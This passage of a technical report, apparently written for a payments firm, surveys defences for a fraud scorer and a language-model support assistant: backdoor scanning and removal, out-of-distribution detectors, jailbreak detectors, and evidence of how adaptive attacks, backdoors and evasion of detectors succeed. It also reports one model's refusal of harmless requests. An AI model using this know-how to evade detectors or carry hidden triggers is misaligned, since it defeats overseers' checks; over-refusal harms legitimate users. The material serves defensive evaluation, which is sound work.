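3. Put each string in front of a few ordinary questions and score the effect. Triggers tend to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal reply, and the model processes them almost independently of the question that follows.
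4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes the replies sharply.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write vulnerable code. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of one is often enough to set off the behaviour. It raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

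Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, and that they mainly studied fixed triggers. The last step also needs a measure suited to the behaviour. They compared replies for similarity to detect the fixed sentence and ran a security checker on the code, but neither method would work well for detecting a biased opinion.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

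Some methods try to disable backdoors without knowing the trigger. Comparing the suspicious model with a clean version of the same model is a simple approach with little practical use, because a firm that had the clean version would use that instead.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, get round this by planting backdoors of their own. They make several pairs of copies of the suspicious model, then train one copy in each pair on clean data plus a new artificial backdoor and the other on the clean data alone. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first's leaves roughly the effect of the artificial backdoor. For example, if a weight starts at 5, and clean training adds 0.2 to both copies while the artificial backdoor adds another 0.6 to the first, the copies end at 5.8 and 5.2. The difference is 0.6, regardless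 of how much any existing backdoor contributed to the original 5.

Li and Kim repeat this with different triggers and behaviours and look for the parts of the network that change every time. They disable or reset those parts in the suspicious model, then fine-tune it lightly to restore its fluency. They report that this removes backdoors that slant the model's sentiment, make it refuse certain requests, or make it insert code, and that it keeps the model useful.

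Their experiments also show why deleting a few layers isn't enough. In a poisoned Llama 2 model, the link between trigger and behaviour was stored redundantly across many layers, in the multilayer perceptrons (the parts of each layer that process every token separately). The backdoor survived until they undid the poisoned changes in 12 consecutive layers, or in four to six if they also undid the changes to the attention parts.

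In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) plant known backdoors in a model to help remove unknown ones. They found that the known and unknown backdoors gather together in the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning the model to give normal answers then removes both. The average success rate of attacks fell to 4.41%, and performance on ordinary tasks stayed within 0.5% of the original. That success rate is still useful to an attacker who knows the trigger. If each attempt independently had a 4.41% chance of success, an attacker who made 16 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time.

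### Would these methods catch an inductive backdoor?

In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments, the poisoned records contained the triggers. Their scanner depends on this, because a model can't leak a trigger that was never in those records. Li and Kim define a backdoor as a learned link between a key and a behaviour. In the *Terminator* example, that link existed before fine-tuning, so removing the kind of link that poisoning creates may leave it intact.

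The most direct evidence comes from another method described earlier, which changed the features that ordinary backdoors share but didn't reliably disable an inductive one. Lin and colleagues' method could fail similarly if inductive backdoors don't gather with the planted ones.

The firm can test these methods on its own model before relying on them. It could train a spare copy to develop a harmless behaviour whose trigger doesn't appear in the training data, confirm that the behaviour has emerged, and then run the scanner and the removal procedure on that copy.

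| Stage | Method | What the firm must know or have | Measured effect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Keyword search or a language model as reader | What to look for | Predicted none of four planted preferences | Low |
| Before training | Injecting the data's average | Questions that reveal the behaviour; access to the model's internals | Right direction for three of the four preferences, with α chosen afterwards | 10–27% of the time for fine-tuning |
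| Before training | Examples in the prompt | Questions that reveal the behaviour | 2–17% misaligned replies for medical and security data, none for insecure code | A few replies |
| During training | KL penalty | A trustworthy original model | Misaligned answers down from 30.3% to 2.8% (32B model) | Little computing; can block unusual tasks |
| During training | Selected ordinary data | Deliberately misaligned models | 30.3% to 4.5% | 5% more data, plus scoring the candidates |
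| During training | Inoculation prompting | A description of the behaviour or of the backdoor | 30.3% to 4.5%, but only 18.8% to 11.5% on the 7B model | Almost none; prompts can bring the behaviour back |
| During training | Persona vector | Instructions that produce the behaviour | 30.3% to 0.6% | Under one GPU-hour; harmed reinforcement learning |
| During training | Concept ablation | Ability to recognise the concept among the model's features | About a tenfold reduction in two models | A sparse autoencoder and human work for each model |
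| During training | Early stopping | Questions that reveal the behaviour | At least 90% of the task learned before detectable misalignment in five of seven runs | Tests of every saved copy |
| After training | Trigger reconstruction | A way to score the behaviour, but not the trigger | Found 36 of 41 fixed-output and 5 of 6 code backdoors | Running the model, with no training |
| After training | Purification with paired copies | Clean data and artificial backdoors | Removed several kinds of backdoor, according to Li and Kim | Several fine-tuning runs and a repair |
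| After training | Gathering known backdoors | Known triggers to plant | Average attack success down to 4.41% | Planting the backdoors, then recovery fine-tuning |

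## Refusing unfamiliar inputs and bounding outputs

Some inputs will be far from anything in the training data, however carefully the payments firm trains its two models. The firm can use an out-of-distribution detector to score how unfamiliar each input is, and not rely on the model when the score passes a threshold. It can also limit the effect of any single output, which helps even when the detector misses an attack.

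### What a detector can measure

The simplest detector flags an input as unfamiliar when the classifier's confidence is low. This fails when confidence grows with distance from the training data. It also fails when the fraud scorer drifts towards its constant answer, because a score of 0.01 amounts to 99% confidence that the payment is legitimate.

Energy is a related measure that uses the raw class scores z₁ to z_K, before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, give the standard formula, which in its simplest form is

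energy = −log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)).

Energy falls as a classifier's raw scores rise, so high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose a classifier gives two classes raw scores of 12 and 10 for one input, and 2 and 0 for another. The margin is 2 in both cases, so the confidence is 88% for each, but the energies are −12.1 and −2.1 because the second input gave weaker evidence for every class. Far from the training data, though, raw scores can grow without limit, which lowers the energy and makes the input look increasingly familiar. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned networks with an energy-based loss, then tested them on random inputs scaled up 10,000 times. On four of five datasets, the detector accepted all of these inputs.

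Distance in feature space avoids this problem. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, describe the Mahalanobis distance, which takes the numbers z in the network's last hidden layer and computes

(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where μ is the average of z for a class and Σ records how the numbers vary together. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class. The same formula also works on raw fields. Suppose the amount of a payment and the age of the account have a correlation of 0.9, because large transfers mostly come from old accounts. A payment two standard deviations above average in both fields has a distance of 4.2. If the amount is just as large but the account is two standard deviations newer than average, the distance is 80. The convex hull could let that second payment through.

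Density methods fit a probability distribution to the training data and flag inputs where the density is low. Rashid and colleagues tested one that fits a mixture of bell curves to the network's features. It flagged every far-away input but did much worse on realistic unfamiliar pictures. With a network trained on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), it accepted 66% of the unfamiliar pictures at a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones.

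In high dimensions, an input can also have a high density and still be unlike real data. If the scorer's 30 fields followed independent bell curves, a payment exactly average in every field would have about three million times the density of a typical payment, but real payments would almost never be close to average in every field. A detector that flags only low densities would miss such a payment, so the firm should flag unusually high densities too. For the same reason, it should flag unusually small Mahalanobis distances.

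### Setting the threshold and choosing a response

The firm can set a threshold without any examples of attacks. It scores a held-out set of ordinary payments and sets the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed, as Gursoy and Mansard do for fixed-threshold use. The held-out set has to be large, because with 200 payments only ten lie above the threshold, and the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 9%.

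The firm must also keep attackers' payments out of that set. If a fraudster's odd but undisputed payments make up 2% of it and all get extreme scores, they take up two of the five percentage points. The new threshold then flags only about 3% of honest payments and lets through more of the strange ones.

When a payment is flagged, the system can ask the customer for further proof of identity, hold the payment for a reviewer, or decline it. The assistant can hand the conversation to a staff member or give a fixed reply. In both cases the response should reveal as little as possible about what triggered it, since an attacker can use that information in the next attempt.

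### Why most alarms are false

Detectors of unfamiliar inputs have the same false-alarm problem as intrusion detectors. Suppose the firm handles 1,000,000 payments, of which 100 are unfamiliar attacks. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks and has a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 95 attacks and 49,995 legitimate payments. Only about one in 530 flagged payments would be an attack, and reviewing them all at three minutes each would take about 2,500 hours.

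For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one legitimate payment in 10,500. Few detectors come near that rate while catching 95% of attacks. The firm will do better with a response that honest customers barely notice, such as a code sent to their phone. Entering the code takes each of the 49,995 honest customers flagged by mistake a few seconds, and a fraudster with a stolen card number usually can't supply it.

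The 95% was also measured on attacks collected beforehand. If each new attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the detector, a fraudster would need 14 attempts for a better-than-even chance of success. After that, the fraudster can keep reusing the payment that worked.

### Attacks on the detectors

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, tested an attack using 11 neural networks and three image datasets. The attack altered an unfamiliar picture until the classifier assigned it to a chosen class with high confidence. Detectors that caught close to 85% of the unaltered pictures missed up to 99.8% of the altered ones.

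Defences against ordinary adversarial examples worked less well against attacks that started from unfamiliar pictures, which succeeded up to four times as often as attacks that started from familiar ones. Adversarial training probably protects mainly inputs close to the training data, and these attacks start farther away. But Sehwag and colleagues found that adding a small number of altered unfamiliar pictures to the training data improved robustness, even against unfamiliar datasets that weren't used in training.

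Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked a wider range of detectors, changing each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 3% of its range. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores 0.5, and a detector that always ranks the pair wrongly scores 0. On CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the best detector scored 0.995 without an attack and 0.000 when they altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures.

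The score of zero exaggerates the problem for the payments firm, because a fraudster wants to disguise their own strange payments and has little reason to make other people's ordinary payments look strange. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered only the unfamiliar pictures, the same detector scored 0.495, which is no better than guessing. For their own detector, ATD, they trained a separate network to tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs, attacking both kinds of input during training. ATD scored 0.862 with only the unfamiliar pictures altered and 0.693 with both sets altered.

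Some earlier defences looked strong because their developers attacked only the classifier. One kept an AUROC of 0.813 under that kind of attack but fell to 0.544 when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector itself. A proper test uses an attack suited to the detector. For example, when a detector has an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, the attack in *HALO* (2025) directly raises or lowers the probability of that class.

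Recent detectors still lose much of their accuracy under attack. The AUROC scores in the table come from different datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the detectors.

| Detector | Pictures | No attack | Under attack | What the attack targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 0.995 | 0.495 | The detector; unfamiliar pictures only |
| ATD (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 0.943 | 0.862 | The detector; unfamiliar pictures only |
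| Few-shot anomaly detector (2025) | MVTec-AD | 0.977 | 0.671 | Every part of the detector |
| TriScore (2026) | ImageNet, average of four networks | 0.827 | 0.658 | The classifier only |

The third row comes from *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), which tested a detector designed to resist attacks. Its AUROC of 0.671 under attack implies a poor detection rate. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold with 5% false alarms would catch about 88% of anomalies before the attack and 15% during it. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows a similar gap between AUROC and error rates. An especially strong attack lowered its detector's AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled the false-positive rate.

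TriScore combines energy with measures of how close the classifier is to changing its answer and how much its answer changes when the picture is flipped or cropped. Against attacks that ignored the detector, it had the highest average AUROC of 16 methods on all four networks. But on one network it would have to flag 89% of ordinary pictures to catch 95% of the attacked ones. Gursoy and Mansard state that TriScore isn't robust against an attacker who targets the detector.

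*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports higher scores, between 0.88 and 0.98, for a method that looks for unusual processing inside a small image classifier. But the four attacks it lists are standard ones, so the scores don't show how well the method would work against an attacker who also tries to fool the detector.

### What no detector can learn

Better engineering can't remove all of these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in several settings, no learning method can use familiar data alone, however much it has, to produce a detector that works for every kind of unfamiliar data in a given range.

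The simplest case is overlap, where an attack can look the same as a legitimate input. Suppose 10% of legitimate payments fall in some region R, and a detector's error is the average of the share of legitimate payments it refuses and the share of attacks it misses. If no attacks fall in R, the detector should accept payments there, for an error of 0. If all the attacks fall in R, accepting payments there gives an error of 50%, while refusing them gives only 5%. The training data contain only legitimate payments, so they are the same in both cases, and the detector can't learn from them whether to accept or refuse payments in R.

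Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is impossible in some cases even without overlap, when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detector comes from a class of limited complexity. Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs, no overlap, and a detector flexible enough that it could in principle memorise every legitimate input and refuse the rest. The set of possible payments is finite, but 30 fields with ten values each already allow 10³⁰ combinations, so the firm will never see them all.

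Another positive result assumes a limit on how densely unfamiliar inputs cluster. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but not for attacks, because a fraudster who finds a small gap will send as many payments through it as he can. The firm can instead restrict the range of possible inputs with a rule that doesn't have to be learned from data, such as refusing every currency it doesn't support.

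### Changing the model so that it admits uncertainty

The detectors above mostly leave the classifier unchanged. Other methods train it to be less confident on unfamiliar inputs, and some of these come with a guarantee.

Hein and colleagues propose adversarial confidence-enhancing training. Half of each training batch consists of ordinary examples and half of noise images, and the training minimises

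ordinary loss + λ × average over noise images of (highest log-confidence within distance ε).

For each noise image, training searches pixel changes of up to ε for the version on which the network is most confident, then lowers the confidence on that version. On CIFAR-10, training on noise without this search cut the average confidence on noise to 10%, but an attacker who searched near the noise images could still raise it to 98.5%. When training included the search, the attacker could raise it only to 11.2%.

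The method did not lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs that resemble the training data. A CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 pictures was 76.4% with or without it. The method also doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the training data. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random images, the CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.9% confidence, although the images typically had to be scaled by a factor of 45 instead of 8. For the CIFAR-100 network, the typical factor didn't change. To apply the method to the fraud scorer, the firm would have to decide what counts as noise, perhaps payments with fields drawn at random from their permitted ranges.

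Rashid and colleagues instead add a "none of these" class whose raw score grows faster than the others. If g₁ to g_d are the network's last features, an ordinary class has a score that is a weighted sum of the g's, while the extra class has

w₁g₁² + … + w_dg_d² + b, with every w positive.

Suppose a model has one feature, g, and scores the "legitimate" class 2g and the extra class 0.1g² − 5. At g = 10 the scores are 20 and 5, so the payment passes as legitimate. At g = 30 they are 60 and 85, so the model chooses the extra class with near-certainty. Rashid and colleagues prove that the model's confidence in any ordinary class cannot approach 100% as an input grows without limit. They also prove that, for ReLU networks, the extra class eventually has the highest score along almost every ray from the origin.

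The experiments agree with the theorem. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, the new method accepted none of the far-away inputs, while the standard network accepted at least 99% of the inputs in almost every set. A network with an ordinary "none of these" class, without the squares, was unreliable. On CIFAR-10 it accepted an average of 20% of far-away inputs over five runs, with an error bar of 20 points, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would give.

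The guarantee depends on features growing. When they shrink instead, as in the drift that Kang and colleagues found, the extra class's score is close to its constant b. In the example above, its score at g = 0 is −5, against 0 for "legitimate", so its probability is under 1%. The extra class can then help only if its training examples included similar inputs. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 random pictures as training examples and left training on deliberately altered pictures to future work.

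A certificate covers small changes to a particular input. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) computes an upper limit on the network's confidence for every input within a fixed distance of an unfamiliar one. It does this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if the margin between two classes is 2x₁ − x₂ and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the margin can rise by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A starting margin of 0.2 therefore can't exceed 0.5, which limits the confidence to about 62%. The ranges become very wide over many layers, so training also has to keep them narrow.

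| Method | What it guarantees | Cost in accuracy | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial confidence-enhancing training | Nothing; lower confidence near noise in tests | CIFAR-10 error 8.87% before, 8.44% after; CIFAR-100 31.97% and 32.24% | Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data; very distant inputs |
| Extra class | No ordinary class approaches full confidence as inputs grow without limit | CIFAR-10 accuracy 94.9% to 93.5%; CIFAR-100 77.3% to 71.9%, or 76.8% if added by fine-tuning | Inputs within the normal range; inputs whose features shrink |
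| Certified low confidence | A limit on confidence within a set distance of each certified input | Little, according to the paper | Inputs that start with high confidence; larger changes |

Adding the extra class by fine-tuning preserves more accuracy than training with it from the start, but detects fewer unfamiliar inputs. Averaged over six unfamiliar test sets, the CIFAR-100 network accepted 77% of pictures without the extra class, 26% when trained with it from the start, and 40% when fine-tuned. Even the version trained from the start accepted about 80% of CIFAR-10 pictures, which are the most similar to the training data. So none of these methods can replace tests on inputs just outside the training data.

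### What counts as unfamiliar text

The firm first has to decide in what way a message to the support assistant should be familiar. Perplexity, the measure from the gibberish experiments, can catch the near-random strings that some automatic attacks add to a request, but it may also flag customers' messages that are in Welsh or have many spelling mistakes. A fluent English question about growing tomatoes has low perplexity but is outside the assistant's intended use, so the firm needs a separate check on the subject. A disguised request for help with card fraud could pass both checks.

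*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes MTK, a detector that tracks how a model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. MTK keeps a reference bank of harmless and openly harmful prompts. At each layer, it ranks these by how close they are to the new prompt and records the rank of the closest harmless one. A harmless prompt might produce ranks of 1, 1, 1 and 1 because its nearest neighbour is harmless at every layer. A jailbreak might start among the harmful prompts and move towards the harmless ones, producing ranks of 9, 7, 3 and 1. A second component, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks.

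MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, so every kind of attack in the tests was new to it. Its AUROC on Llama 2 averaged 0.94 across ten kinds of attack. With a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught 95% of jailbreaks and flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The 2% figure matters to the payments firm because honest customers will ask how criminals steal card details.

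Zhang and colleagues built the attacks from a public collection of harmful requests, and they name the same collection as a possible source for the reference bank. MTK was therefore recognising new disguises for subjects that may already have been in the bank. The payments firm should put its own prohibited requests in the bank and test MTK on subjects it has left out of the bank.

Zhang and colleagues also attacked detectors with full knowledge of how they worked. An older method, HiddenDetect, compares the numbers a model computes for a prompt with a direction associated with refusals. On Llama 2, 81% of attacks on HiddenDetect got a harmful answer and 78% did so undetected, so it caught only about 4% of the successful attacks. MTK caught 85% of attacks designed to evade it on another model, Vicuna. But if each attempt had an independent 15% chance of escaping, an attacker would have a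 56% chance of evading MTK at least once in five attempts. Llama 2 and Vicuna are also small and several years old.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* tests internal signals in a different way, using small language models that judge whether sums are correct. The models judge correctly when the prompt names Alice, but when it names Bob they follow a false rule that adds one to the first digit of the answer. The detector separated the two cases perfectly, even though the models answer only "True" or "False". This is encouraging for finding hidden behaviour, but the name in the prompt makes these cases easier to detect than a disguised request.

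### Controls outside the model

The firm can enforce some limits with ordinary software, which works the same way however the model extrapolates. The simplest limit is a permitted range for each input. In an earlier example, a fraudulent payment had a raw score of 2.2, and each step of one standard deviation in one field lowered it by 0.5. If the firm accepts at most three steps, changing that field alone can't lower the raw score below 0.7, a fraud score of 0.67. But a fraudster who can move ten fields by three steps each can lower the raw score to −0.8, a fraud score of 0.31, even if each step lowers it by only 0.1. The firm should therefore also check combinations of inputs, such as a large transfer from a new account.

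Payments outside the range should go to a reviewer. Some systems instead replace an extreme value with the nearest permitted one before scoring, so a transfer of $5 million is scored as if it were at the limit. This keeps the model's input within the familiar range but hides the unusual amount that was the reason for concern.

Output limits restrict the damage from a wrong answer. If a new account can send at most $500 a day without an identity check, a fraudster with 20 accounts can take at most $10,000 a day, even if the scorer approves everything. The assistant shouldn't be able to issue refunds or change an address by itself. It also shouldn't have access to the internal rules for identity checks, because it can't reveal a document it has never received. It can still give harmful advice based on its general knowledge.

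Rate limits make searching harder. With a limit of five attempts per card per day, an attacker needs seven cards to finish the 31-query field-by-field search in a day. The limit doesn't stop attackers from practicing on a copy of the model, which is easiest to do with the assistant because its original weights are public.

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Input ranges | Extreme values in a single field | Unusual combinations of permitted values |
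| Output limits | Large losses from any one decision or account | Many small losses; harmful text |
| Human review | Attacks that a trained person would recognise | Attacks that look ordinary, or that arrive when reviewers are overloaded |
| Rate limits | Long searches on the live system | Practice on a copy; attackers with many accounts |

Reviewers need protection from overload, because a fraudster can fill the queue with small, strange payments before sending the one he cares about. If the queue is full, the system should hold new payments rather than approve them automatically. Reviewers should also check a small random sample of payments that the system approved. A sample of one in 1,000 will almost certainly miss a trick used once, but if a fraudster uses the trick 1,000 times, the sample has a 63% chance of including at least one of those payments.

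## Judging what the tests and defences prove

Suppose the payments firm draws 3,000 prohibited requests at random from a large collection, and its assistant refuses every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The firm can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% for requests drawn in the same way. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't rule out 0.1%. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 10,000 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 99.995%.

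The calculation also assumes that the 3,000 requests are independent. If the firm wrote 30 requests and made 100 small variations of each, and the assistant responds the same way to every variation of a request, the firm has effectively run only 30 tests, and the upper limit rises to 9.5%.

### Why an attacker finds what a random test misses

Suppose the fraud scorer approves a certain kind of fraudulent payment only when each of five fields falls in one particular tenth of its range. If a tester picks each field's value independently and uniformly at random, one payment in 100,000 on average will meet all five conditions, and a test of 3,000 payments has a 97% chance of missing the weakness. Now suppose the score also drops a little whenever another field enters the right tenth. Someone who sees the scores can then find the right tenth for one field at a time, in at most 50 attempts. A fraudster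 who sees only approvals and refusals can't do this on the live system, but may be able to on a substitute model.

The firm can still use statistics if it counts searches instead of inputs. If it runs 30 independent searches of up to 2,000 queries each and they all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate of such searches is again 9.5%. That is higher than 0.1%, but it measures something closer to what a fraudster does. The limit applies only to searches of that kind and size, and a better search might succeed every time.

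A certificate that covers small changes to a given payment proves less than the firm needs to know, because a fraudster can submit any payment that reaches his account. Gilmer and colleagues also advise checking whether the attacker has an easier route that doesn't rely on the model making a mistake. For example, a fraudster could talk a member of staff into releasing a held payment without having to fool the scorer.

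### How seven of nine defences failed in 2018

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences against small changes to images, all from papers accepted at one of the field's main conferences. They broke six completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each pixel changes. The seven defences made the gradient useless but did not remove the model's mistakes. Athalye and colleagues call this obfuscated gradients. A scorer that rounded every amount to the nearest $100 would have the same effect. Changing $4,020 by a dollar doesn't change the score, so a search that follows the gradient stops there, even if cutting the amount to $3,940 would lower the score.

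An attacker can bypass a defence that relies on rounding by calculating the score with the rounding and the gradient without it. Other defences changed each image at random, and Athalye and colleagues defeated them by averaging the gradient over many random changes.

One defence replaced each pixel value with a series of steps. Combined with adversarial training, it had seemed to keep 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had learned to resist only that one. Another defence, PixelDefend, moved each picture back towards the data manifold before classifying it. Its accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

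Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of obfuscated gradients. For example, a defence is suspect if random guessing finds errors that a gradient search misses, or if allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful. Researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the signs don't cover every case, so their absence isn't conclusive.

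### The same mistake with language models

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that researchers who defend language models have largely forgotten this lesson. Many test their defences on a fixed set of old attacks, or with a general-purpose search that uses little computing power and isn't tailored to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. They used gradients, automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, including more than 500 participants in an online competition. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority. Against two defences that mark or repeat trusted text in the prompt, fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive search succeeded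 more than 95% of the time.

The researchers chose whichever attack seemed most likely to break each defence and assumed plenty of computing power. Their results therefore show that the defences can be broken, but not how much a fraudster would have to spend. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can beat it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for research, but a delay can still help a firm, as it did with the retrained Go programs, by giving staff time to notice the attempts. A delay helps less with the assistant, because its original weights are public.

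### What a gap of 47 points measures

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 safety, security and privacy tests on 121 language models and checked whether a model that does well on one category of a test also does well on the others. For each test, they subtracted each model's worst category score from its best, then averaged these gaps across the models. Suppose one model resists 95%, 80% and 40% of attempts at three kinds of jailbreak, and another resists 90%, 85% and 70%. Their gaps are 55 and 20 points, which average 37.5.

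The published average was 47.0 points for jailbreaks and 13.6 for out-of-distribution inputs. The out-of-distribution test asked models to judge the sentiment of texts that had typing errors or had been rewritten in styles such as Shakespeare's. These changes are fairly mild, so the 13.6 doesn't show that models handle unfamiliar inputs evenly when nobody is attacking them. The 47.0 may also be somewhat high, because it is almost at the top of its published 95% interval (38.9 to 47.1).

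The scores for individual models are more useful to a reviewer. The table gives the percentage of attacks that each of five models resisted. The last column covers attacks by a language model that kept rewriting its prompts in response to the replies.

| Model | Known jailbreak methods | Ciphers and encodings | Attacker that rewrites its prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |
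| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |

A buyer would have little reason to prefer one of these models based on the first two columns, but their scores differ widely in the third. The 47-point figure doesn't include this difference, because Deniz and colleagues calculated gaps within each test, not between tests. Qwen's high scores also came with a drawback, since it accepted only 43% of one set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

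Even the last column is a weak test by Nasr and colleagues' standard, because the attacker used the same general method on every model. A high score there is therefore only modest evidence of safety, though a low score is a clear warning. Deniz and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, in English, with random variation switched off, so the scores don't measure the effect of repeating a request many times. The ranking's short names could also mislead a buyer. It lists GPT-5-mini as "GPT-5" and Claude Haiku 4.5 as "Claude-4.5", so a firm using a larger model from the same family can't rely on the score.

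### A backdoor that needs the buyer's help

In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in image models that buyers customise by visual prompt learning. The buyer leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns a border of pixels that adapts the model to a new task when added to every picture. The backdoor works only if a picture has both the learned border and the attacker's trigger. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reports that, in one test without the border, the trigger succeeded 0.10% of the time, the same as in a clean model. With the border, it succeeded close to 99% of the time on standard image tests.

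Yang and colleagues tried six published defences. Three were detectors, which they ran on six backdoored models. Two of the detectors missed all six, and the third reliably caught only two. The other three defences try to remove backdoors. One left the attack working in the models they tested. Of the two they tried on a single model, one removed the backdoor but cut accuracy on the buyer's task from 78% to 52%, and the other left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 14%.

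Yang and colleagues say most of the defences failed because the backdoor is dormant until the buyer customises the model. This can't fully explain why the detectors failed, because the researchers ran them on customised models, with the learned border already in place. Scanning again after customisation is still sensible, but it wouldn't have been enough in this experiment.

The attack works only if the supplier knows roughly what the buyer will use the model for and the buyer follows the supplier's instructions for matching the old categories to the new ones. Help Net Security adds that researchers have no record of the attack in deployed systems. The payments firm customises its assistant differently, by fine-tuning, so the result doesn't apply directly. The result still gives the firm a reason to test the exact combination of weights, instructions and added components that it will deploy.

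### What a reviewer should require

1. **A specific claim.** Athalye and colleagues recommend stating the result, the changes allowed and the attacker's access in one testable sentence. For the scorer, this could be: "An attacker who knows the design but not the weights, controls eight named fields and makes 2,000 queries will find an approved fraudulent payment of over $500 in fewer than 10% of searches."
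2. **Withheld attack families.** Someone other than the defence's developers should keep several kinds of attack secret until the defence is finished. If the developers then change the defence in response to the results, they need new families for the next test. Success against a few families proves little. Even if future families were like random draws from the same pool, five failed attacks out of five would leave an upper limit of 45%.
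3. **Adaptive attacks with a stated budget.** The attackers should know the finished defence in full. The report should give their queries, computing costs and working hours. The budget should reflect what a fraudster could earn, so $100 of computing isn't a serious test if a successful attack would bring in $10,000 a day.
4. **Proof that the attack works.** The testers should first run it on the same model without the defence. If it fails there too, its failure against the defended model means nothing.
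5. **The worst result for each input.** Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40% of inputs, but on different ones. The defence has failed on 80% of inputs, although each attack's own figure is only 40%.
6. **Several training seeds.** The report should give each result separately, because an average can hide one badly behaved copy. The testers must also include the copy that the firm will deploy.
7. **New tests after every fine-tune.** A change to the assistant's instructions, the detector or the input limits should also trigger them, since a weakness may appear only in a new combination.
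8. **The effect on honest customers.** A system that refuses everything would pass all the attack tests.

### What official texts require

The NIST taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary guidance. It defines kinds of attack and describes known mitigations and their limits, but doesn't set a pass mark. It covers mismatched generalisation as a cause of jailbreaks, but has no category for inductive backdoors because it came out in March 2025, before Betley and colleagues described them.

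Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

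The article doesn't mention behaviour that arises by generalisation, although its wording is broad enough to cover some cases. If a vendor planted harmless facts that together suggest a persona, this would probably count as data poisoning. Emergent misalignment caused by an honest mistake might count as a fault in the system. The article doesn't explain how to test for either problem.

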